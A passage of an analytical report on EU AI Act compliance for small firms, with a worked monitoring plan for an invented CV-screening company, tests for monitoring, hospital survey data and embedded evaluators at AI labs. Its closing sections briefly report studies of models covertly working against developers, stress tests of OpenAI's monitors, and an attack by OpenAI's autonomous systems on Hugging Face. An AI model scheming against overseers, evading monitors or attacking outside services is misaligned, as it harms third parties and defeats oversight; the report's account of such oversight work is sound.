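Both points are fair, but so is the addition. The study gives €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a firm of 100 people without a quality management system. That is a reasonable worst case but a poor guide to what a typical firm will pay. Neither side offered data on whether most small AI firms already have such a system, though Renda and colleagues thought small firms less likely to have one.

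Newer estimates are also calculations, not records of what firms spent. The consultancy Intellera (2022) modelled costs for a small or medium-sized provider in four ways and got totals from €229,444 to almost €4 million, a seventeenfold range that mostly reflects the choice of method. The highest figure comes from treating compliance as a share of the value of the AI market. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the alternative method, which adds up software development and compliance work, gives €301,200.

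Intellera puts the €301,200 at 1.3 per cent of revenue, which implies a firm with revenue of about €23 million. For the company, the same sum would be 7.5 per cent of revenue.

The evidence is better on the price of outside assessment, which matters to small firms that make biometric or medical AI. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what this certification body plans to charge once it is approved to assess AI systems under the Act. A day's assessment of a quality management system costs €2,390, compared with €1,550 in the 2021 study. A review of the product's documentation takes at least three days at €4,356 a day, so it costs at least €13,000, compared with €3,000 to €7,500 in the study. Even with the 15 per cent discount for small firms, both fees are higher than the study's figures.

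### What the law relaxes for smaller firms

The 2026 amendments ease some duties for SMEs (fewer than 250 staff) and small mid-caps (firms too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 staff). Both categories also have financial limits. The company is an SME.

| Article | What changes | SME | Small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Simplified form for the technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| 17 | Quality management system in proportion to the firm's size | Yes | Yes |
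| 63 | Simplified version of some parts of that system | Yes, if independent | No |
| 99 | Lower limit on fines | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices |
| 72 and 73 | Monitoring after release, and incident reports | No relief | No relief |

Under the amended Article 11, the Commission must create a short form for the technical documentation. A firm that wants to simplify its documentation must use this form, and outside assessors must accept it. The form still has to cover everything on the Act's list of required contents. The company will save time on writing, but it will still have to test the screener to get results to report.

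Article 17 lets a firm fit its quality management system to its size. One page could explain who may suspend the screener in a firm where everyone knows the founder. The article also requires providers to keep the rigour and level of protection needed for their systems to comply, so the company can shorten its procedures but can't drop the checks behind them.

Article 63 goes further, but only for SMEs without "partner" or "linked" enterprises, roughly those in which no other firm holds a quarter or more of the shares. Some investors, such as venture capital funds, can hold more. Before the amendment, only firms with fewer than ten staff could use Article 63. If the bank bought a quarter of the company to secure its supply of the screener, the company would lose this relief. A quarter of the bank's staff would also count towards the company's size, so it would eventually stop being an SME.

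The amended text sets no deadline for the Article 11 form or for the guidelines on which parts of the quality management system a firm may simplify under Article 63. Firms can't safely plan on either until the Commission publishes it.

The relief on fines is the easiest to quantify. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the Act allows a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm and whichever is lower for an SME. The company's maximum is therefore €120,000 rather than €15 million, which is almost four times its revenue. The bank's maximum is €120 million. National rules on penalties must also take account of whether a smaller firm could survive the fine.

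None of this reduces what a provider must monitor and report. The European Commission's *Article 63* states that a firm using the simplified system must still follow the rules on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for use, human oversight, accuracy, security, post-market monitoring and serious incidents. The firm has the same 15 days to report a serious incident as a provider with a legal department.

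Small deployers get even less relief, because everything in these articles except the limit on fines is for providers. A recruitment agency with ten staff that uses the screener still has all of a deployer's duties under Article 26, and it depends on the company to write instructions that ten people can follow.

The European Commission justified the amendments it proposed in 2025 by saying that compliance affects smaller firms disproportionately. It projected savings of about €297 million to €433 million, but this total covers firms of all sizes, public authorities and the public. The proposal had no formal impact assessment because the Commission regarded the amendments as technical.

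### Few people, few cases and little bargaining power

Even if compliance were free, a small firm would still have some problems, because the engineer who runs the monitoring also builds the product. When a release breaks, the engineer repairs it and nobody looks at the measurements that week, when a new fault is most likely. For *Lightweight AI Governance (LAIG) Framework for SMEs*, Młodawski and Wolniak interviewed five Polish start-ups with 10 to 60 staff and found that teams weighed governance work against tight development schedules, the money they had left and investors' deadlines. Teams will usually put these pressures ahead of monitoring that has no fixed date.

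Small firms also have fewer cases to learn from. A start-up that scores 200 CVs a month would need almost two months to collect enough CVs for one standard accuracy check, and any fault would keep affecting applicants in the meantime.

#### Depending on a supplier

The company rents the language model inside its screener from a supplier. It can't inspect the model or stop the supplier from withdrawing it, and it has only the supplier's published documentation to rely on. Because it is one of many customers, threatening to leave would give it little leverage.

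The amended Article 25 helps the company somewhat. A provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or tool inside it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. But the article doesn't specify how much information is enough, and a large supplier will probably offer every customer the same standard terms. The company should at least ask for notice before a model changes, a fixed version number and a contact for incidents.

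A firm that turns someone else's finished chatbot into a CV screener comes under a different part of the article. The original provider has to help unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the small firm with all of a provider's duties and no documentation from the original provider.

Using free models doesn't remove the burden on small firms. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, reports that developers of high-risk systems find it harder to get compliance information when they work with open-source models. A firm that downloads such a model may have no supplier to ask for that information.

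The company can reduce its dependence on its current supplier by keeping an alternative ready. Every few months, it can run a rival supplier's model on the 400 CVs that experienced recruiters have already judged. This costs little and shows whether a switch would be safe.

#### Depending on a customer

The company also has little leverage over the bank. If the bank refuses to supply its monthly pass rates for men and women, the company is unlikely to give up its largest customer. It does better to build the exchange into the product, for example by giving the bank a monthly report that depends on those figures.

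### What small firms do more easily

Being small also helps the company. The bank took 14 days to pass the career-break fault along, but the company's engineer, product manager and founder can meet and decide what to do the same morning.

A small firm with only one product knows where its logs are and which alerts matter. It doesn't have to rank 20 systems or agree on a common format for their records.

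The small company's greatest advantage may be that one person can know the whole system. An engineer who changed the prompt on Tuesday and hears on Thursday that a customer is getting odd scores will probably connect the two at once. At the bank, one department could know about the change and another about the odd scores, without anyone connecting them. The company still needs a second person who can run the checks and has practised doing so, in case the engineer leaves.

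### A minimum programme for the company

If the company can't manage the full monthly accuracy check, its recruiter can read 128 CVs a month, a third of the usual sample, and the company can combine three months of results. The figures below are estimates for the invented company.

| Monthly task | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 128 randomly chosen CVs without seeing the scores | Recruiter | 11 |
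| Calculate accuracy, and compare pass rates for women and men | Engineer | 3 |
| Look at the weekly test on 50 fixed CVs, and at any alerts | Engineer | 3 |
| Read suppliers' notices, complaints and the bank's figures | Product manager | 3 |
| Update the records | Product manager and engineer | 4 |
| Meet, decide what to do and write it down | Founder, product manager and engineer | 3 |
| Compare the records with the live system, and practise withdrawing a version (twice a year, averaged) | Product manager and engineer | 3 |
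| Total | | 30 |

Each month, software could draw the sample on the first working day, the recruiter could finish within a week, and the three colleagues could meet on the second Thursday. They would meet even if the results looked fine, because otherwise a month without a meeting could mean either that nothing was wrong or that nobody had looked.

The smaller sample takes longer to catch small faults than large ones. If accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent, the chance of detecting the fall with a sample of 128 CVs is about 98 per cent. If accuracy falls to 92 per cent, the chance is slightly less than half in any one month, and about 80 per cent once the company has three months of results since the fall. Each month of delay means about 60 more wrong scores. The company should state this trade-off in its monitoring plan so that a regulator or customer can challenge it.

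Of the options in the table, comparing pass rates gives the most benefit for the effort. It uses the scores of all applicants whose sex the customers report, so it requires no extra reading, and it would have revealed the career-break fault within a month.

At €32 an hour, 30 hours a month costs about €11,500 a year. At twice that wage it costs €23,000, or 0.6 per cent of revenue. This is much less than the full-time post in the 2021 study, but it covers only the minimum work needed to notice problems. It leaves out building the log, collecting the first baseline, on-call pay, outside legal and security advice, a provider's other duties, and the time spent repairing real faults.

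The company could keep its records the way Młodawski and Wolniak do, storing the technical documentation as seven text files alongside the program code. A language model drafts the text and marks uncertain statements, and the release software blocks a new version until a person has resolved every mark. Engineers can use tools they already know, and the company doesn't have to buy separate compliance software.

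The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical 40-person credit-scoring firm whose documentation came to 17 pages. In the example, the developers are comfortable with the method and the managers are pleased, but because the firm is invented, this doesn't show that the method saves time. Młodawski and Wolniak warn that their light version may not be enough for high-risk systems such as recruitment tools, and that it can miss hidden bias. A company using the method would still need its own measurements.

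### Ways to share the cost

Small firms could share the cost of work that each needs but none can afford alone. Participants in Renda and colleagues' workshop suggested shared platforms for quality management, and some pointed to Singapore, which subsidises testing for small firms.

| Arrangement | What it can cover | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by the model's supplier | Outages, misuse, faults that affect every customer | Check whether the CV scores are right |
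| Public guides and sector bodies | Templates, definitions, test scenarios | Measure its own system in use |
| Shared services | Statistics, security tests, legal deadlines | Make the decisions and answer for them |
| Regulatory sandbox | Supervised development and testing before release | Monitor the system after release |

Relying on the supplier's monitoring is the cheapest option for a small firm because the price of the model already includes it. But the supplier sees only requests and answers. If a bank uses the model to screen CVs, the supplier doesn't know what a good CV looks like for the job, and it can't distinguish a prompt that marks women down for career breaks from any other.

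Public guides give the company a starting point. AESIA's *Quality management system guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisor, explains how to build such a system article by article. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) turns six uses of AI in finance into 107 detailed test scenarios, which a language model drafted and people checked at each stage. A small lender might adapt some of them. None concerns recruitment, so the makers of CV screeners would have to write their own, perhaps through a trade association.

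Shared services could bring the largest savings. If five firms like the company split the study's full-time post, each would pay about €12,500 a year, or 0.3 per cent of revenue, for one day a week of the specialist's time. The firms may be competitors, so they would have to agree on what the specialist can tell each of them about faults found at the others. Intellera estimated that public innovation hubs and testing facilities could cut costs by 24 per cent, from €301,200 to €229,444, but called for research to test the model.

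In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before release. The amended Act requires every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or with other states. A sandbox could help the company design its log and monitoring plan before the high-risk duties begin four months later.

The amendments also allow an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller firms. It is open only to systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, which are mainly those built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or a firm in its group. The company built its screener on another firm's model, so it would have to use a national sandbox.

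### Should small firms get more relief?

ACT (2026), an association that lobbies for small technology firms, welcomed the amendments but argues that they leave the main burden in place. It says that postponing a deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper and that the law brought few of the practical tools its members had asked for. It also doubts that there will be enough outside assessors by December 2027, though this matters little for a CV screener.

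High fixed costs can also keep firms out of the market. Some people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid making regulated AI systems. This could harm job applicants as well as the firms. If the number of companies making CV screeners falls from ten to two, a fault in one screener will affect far more people, and a bank that is unhappy with its supplier will have only one alternative. Renda and colleagues nevertheless expected only a moderate effect on the survival of small firms if the rules covered high-risk systems alone.

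The argument against further relief is that a firm's size is a poor guide to how many people its system can harm. A faulty score that loses an applicant a job does the same damage whether the software came from a small firm or a large one. The company, with 40 staff, scores 24,000 CVs a year, or 600 per employee, compared with 60 loan applications per employee at the bank. If it sold its screener to ten more banks, it could score hundreds of thousands of people a year and still be an SME.

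Each argument is right about a different part of the work. The length of a procedure can reasonably depend on how many people have to follow it, but how closely a firm monitors its system should depend on how many people the system affects and how badly it can hurt them. The Act mostly makes this distinction, since it ties the quality management system to the provider's size and post-market monitoring to the technology and its risks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* takes a similar view of simplification in general, treating it as clearer rules and responsibilities rather than deregulation.

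A small firm can't shrink its accuracy check in proportion to its revenue without losing the ability to detect faults. If governments want small firms in this market, they would do better to pay for shared reviewers and test sets than to let those firms measure less.

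## Checking whether the monitoring works

To find out whether its monitoring works, a company has to introduce a test fault and check whether the monitoring detects it. A monitoring plan that looks complete can still miss faults. For example, the company may hold its monthly meetings and keep good minutes while its software compares scores with an outdated baseline.

### Five tests and their pass marks

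The pass marks below are judgements based on the two organisations' own figures, so other firms will need different ones.

| Test | The company passes if | The bank passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a fault | Staff find it by the next monthly meeting | An alert appears within two weeks, and the head of recruitment hears of it within one working day |
| Replay an old incident | The first monthly comparison reveals the career-break fault | The career-break fault sets off an alert by 15 February |
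| Trace a decision to its documents | Staff trace five decisions, each within an hour, with no missing link | Staff trace 20 decisions, one per system, each within a working day, with no missing link |
| Count alerts closed without investigation | There are none in the last quarter | There are at most five in a random sample of 100 |
| Rehearse a shutdown | Staff withdraw a version within two hours on a Sunday | IT disconnects the screener within an hour, on a deputy's order |

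Someone who didn't build the monitoring should run the tests. At the bank, internal audit is a natural choice. At the company, the product manager can run them without warning the engineer. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not when.

#### Planting a fault

The tester alters a copy of the log and runs the monitoring software on that copy, so the test doesn't affect any applicant's real score. For example, the tester could lower the scores of CVs with career breaks by six points, as the faulty version 4.1 did.

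Suppose the bank now compares women's and men's pass rates every week, using the latest two weeks of applications. If the gap is 12 percentage points, as in February, and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, the check has about a 97 per cent chance of raising an alert once the fault has lasted two weeks. The company compares pass rates only once a month, so a fault planted on the first day of one month could go unnoticed until the second Thursday of the next, about six weeks later. If the founder finds that too slow, the company could compare pass rates weekly without reading more CVs, but the bank would have to send its figures weekly too.

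The tester should note when the fault began, when the alert appeared, when somebody opened it and when the person with authority to act heard about it. If the alert appears on day 8 and nobody opens it until day 12, better detection software won't shorten that four-day delay.

Catching one test fault is weak evidence that monitoring works, because monitoring that catches only half of all faults would pass a single test half the time. It would pass five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. The five faults should also be of different kinds, such as a wrong unit in a data feed or a log that stops arriving. The stopped log is especially worth including because software that receives no data may raise no alert, and the dashboard then looks normal.

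The tester must end the exercise before anyone suspends the screener or writes to the authority, and must label the altered copy so that nobody later mistakes it for the real log.

#### Replaying an old incident

A replay means running the log from a past incident through today's monitoring, one day at a time, to see when an alert would appear. In the career-break case, the company released the faulty version on 1 February and the bank's alert came on 1 March. In a replay with the weekly comparison, the alert should come by 15 February.

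The tester should also replay a quiet month, because monitoring that constantly raises alerts would pass any incident replay. The screener's 60 daily tests should produce about 18 false alerts in a month. More than 25 would suggest the thresholds are too sensitive.

Replays tend to make the monitoring look better than it is, because staff often design their checks in response to the incident they replay. The bank can make the test harder by using faults that occurred at other organisations. For example, it could simulate a drop in the quality of its complaint summaries as steep as the one UW Health had in its diagnosis coding after a template change.

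#### Tracing a decision

The tester picks an applicant at random, perhaps someone the bank rejected four months ago, and asks staff to find the log entry, the score, the model version, the documentation for that version, its test results and the name of the person who approved it. If staff choose the case themselves, they will probably choose one with complete records.

A missing link, such as a log entry without a version number, is a failure however quickly staff find everything else.

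Tracing in the other direction, from a documented claim to the evidence for it, is also useful. If the documentation states that a recruiter reads every CV scoring 70 or more, the tester can take ten such CVs from the log and look for evidence that a recruiter opened them. This can expose a false statement in a file that looks complete. Most studies of documentation don't attempt this kind of check.

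#### Counting unexamined alerts

An alert counts as uninvestigated if the record doesn't show what somebody looked at and what they concluded. The company should have about 54 false alerts a quarter, few enough for the product manager to read every record. The bank has about 1,100, so its auditors can take a random sample of 100. If one alert in ten went uninvestigated, the bank would have about a 6 per cent chance of passing.

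Closing times can also help show whether alerts were investigated. A proper investigation takes about 20 minutes, so 30 alerts closed in the same minute need an explanation. People can write a plausible note without investigating, so a second person should reopen a few closed alerts and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

Too few alerts can also be a bad sign. The company expects about four false alerts a week. If they occurred independently, the chance of a week with none would be only about 1.5 per cent. The measurements overlap, so the true chance is higher, but a week without alerts is still a good reason to check that the software is running.

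#### Rehearsing a shutdown

The bank can rehearse stopping the CV screener for a real working day, because recruiters can read that day's CVs by hand. The head of recruitment should be unavailable during the exercise, so that the deputy has to give the order. Afterwards, the tester checks whether recruiters can still see old scores in a saved list or spreadsheet, since disconnecting the screener achieves little if people keep using its output.

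Loan scoring is too important to stop for a drill. The bank could instead send 100 of its 4,800 daily applications through the fallback and compare the results. This would show whether the fallback works, but not whether it could handle the full volume.

### What hospitals report about their monitoring

Few organisations publish results of tests like these. The best data on how monitoring varies with organisation size come from surveys in which American hospitals reported their own practices.

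*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a survey from the American Hospital Association. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent the rest. Seventy-one per cent of hospitals used predictive AI as part of their electronic records. These models estimate such things as a patient's risk of falling.

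Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 79 per cent evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, including 58 per cent that did so for all or most. About 3 per cent said they monitored none, and 18 per cent answered "don't know". The share of "don't know" answers is worrying because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT.

| Type of hospital | Share monitoring all or most models |
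|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Independent | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% |

These figures fit the "all or most" measure, since the size groups average about 58 per cent and none reaches 79, but the appendix doesn't label them that way.

The gap between independent hospitals and members of a larger system is 24 percentage points, twice the gap between the smallest and largest hospitals. One plausible reason is that a small hospital in a large system can use the system's specialists. If so, the gap supports the case for small AI firms sharing reviewers and statisticians. But the table doesn't adjust for other differences, such as the records software hospitals use. Hospitals using the leading supplier's software reported 63 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the others.

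In 74 per cent of the hospitals, more than one person or body was accountable for evaluating the models, and a quarter of hospitals named four. The most common was a committee for predictive AI, at 66 per cent, followed by heads of departments at 60 per cent. Chang and colleagues compare this to the three lines of defence banks use to manage risk. It is equally possible that none of them had the final say, because hospitals could tick every answer that applied and didn't have to state who made the final decision.

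#### The spread of generative AI

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey and found that 31.5 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in their records systems. It also found that 53.3 per cent monitored most or all of their predictive models. This is lower than the 58 per cent because the paper counted a different group of hospitals, including some whose models weren't part of the records system.

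Hospitals don't seem to have made monitoring a condition for adopting generative AI. Among hospitals that monitored most or all of their predictive models, 40.4 per cent already used generative AI, compared with 39.4 per cent of the others. By these figures, nearly half of the generative AI users in this group didn't monitor most of their predictive models. Hospitals that monitored were much more likely to plan to adopt generative AI within a year (39.4 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent of the others), so some of the more careful hospitals may have been waiting.

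In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that 81 per cent of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025 and 77 per cent used generative AI. The most common use, in 73 per cent of hospitals, was writing notes from a recording of the consultation. The 2024 questions about monitoring covered only predictive models, so they can't be used to estimate how many hospitals check those notes.

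#### What the answers leave out

The 2024 survey asked about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked each model once, a month after installing it, could truthfully answer "all models". Nobody inspected the hospitals' logs or planted a fault to see whether it would be detected. The 79 per cent is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of hospitals with working monitoring, among those that knew the answer. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reviewed 22 studies of AI in hospitals and found too little use of continuous surveillance.

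### Firms that overstate their compliance

*APPRAISE* (Dey and Bhaumik, 2024), a Dutch study, tried to measure the difference between how well firms think they comply with the EU AI Act and what they do. Organisations developing AI products answered 49 questions about their activities, such as how often they monitored a model, and 27 about how compliant they thought they were. The survey ran from June to November 2023, when the Act was still a draft. Of the 42 responses, the researchers kept the 34 given with an interviewer's help and dropped the other eight as unreliable.

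The average score for activities was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 80 per cent of the organisations rated their compliance higher than their activities justified. Monitoring had the lowest activity score of the five topics, at 0.51, while the other four scored around 0.60.

The activity score is also self-reported, but its questions are more specific. It is easier to agree that the firm has clear quality standards than to exaggerate how often it monitors the model. Because the two scores come from different questions, part of the gap between them could arise from people's tendency to agree with general statements.

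The finding that smaller organisations scored lower is weaker than it looks. The questions were about how many professionals monitored the systems and how many employees managed their risks, so a firm with more staff could score higher without monitoring any better. The test statistic Dey and Bhaumik report, 3.841, is also exactly the conventional cut-off for significance in this kind of test, so either the result was borderline or they printed the cut-off instead of the result.

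Their two case studies suggest the opposite. A global manufacturer scored 0.75 overall but only 0.34 on monitoring, while a start-up making AI for schools scored 0.57 overall and 0.51 on monitoring. The researchers looked at one part of the manufacturer, a business it had bought a year earlier and deliberately not yet integrated. This business hadn't yet adopted the manufacturer's procedures, and most of its data specialists stayed less than two years. The start-up had no defined compliance process either, and it overstated its compliance much more than the manufacturer's business did.

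BSI's more recent *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) reports that 34 per cent of large enterprises have an AI governance programme, compared with 16 per cent of SMEs. BSI sells training and other services for AI management systems, so it gains if firms worry about this gap. A footnote credits the figures to a March 2026 survey by the research firm Foundry, but they may come from BSI's own 2025 survey, in which 24 per cent of business leaders reported having such a programme. In the 2025 survey, 35 per cent formally assessed the performance of their AI systems, which is closer to monitoring, but BSI doesn't break this figure down by company size.

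### Outside assessors at AI laboratories

Organisations tend to overrate themselves, so outside review is valuable. The most ambitious recent attempts at it are at the companies that build the most advanced models. Their arrangements also show how much the usefulness of a review depends on what the reviewer may see and publish.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses much of the risk, because the risk depends partly on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. An assessor can check that coverage only from inside the company. Apollo Research is an assessor, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the same reasoning applies to the bank, whose recruiters may rely on scores that no monitoring covers.

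#### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove some sensitive information.

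That power has already affected a published assessment. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

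Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to act as a check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw the access it granted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor acts for a regulator and the bank can't simply ask the supervisor to leave. An assessor without a regulator's powers can still find and publish a problem, but can't make the company fix it.

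#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later, the company published principles for such work, including time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

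| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

METR's work on monitoring comes closest to planting a fault. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says that METR recently stress-tested the company's monitors and that the two organisations have preliminarily agreed on another such assessment.

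The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and states that the access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff involved and may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

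Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

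The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

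#### The White House commitments

Anthropic's announcement also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. That deadline is a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

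#### Whether staff can speak to assessors

Assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. For example, a log may show only that an alert was closed, while the analyst who closed it knows whether anybody had time to investigate.

A dispute at OpenAI matters for outside assessment. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that its policies on handling sensitive information were breached. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way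 of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

According to NPR, Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The three researchers have said they fear that the company's communications about the dismissals discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, other employees may now hesitate to answer an assessor's questions, especially if they are unsure what they may share.

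The company and the bank can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing the rules before an assessment begins. Their contract could let the bank's auditors question the company's engineer about the screener without the founder in the room. The company would check the auditors' written report for trade secrets before anyone outside the bank saw it, so the engineer wouldn't have to judge during the conversation which answers were safe to give.
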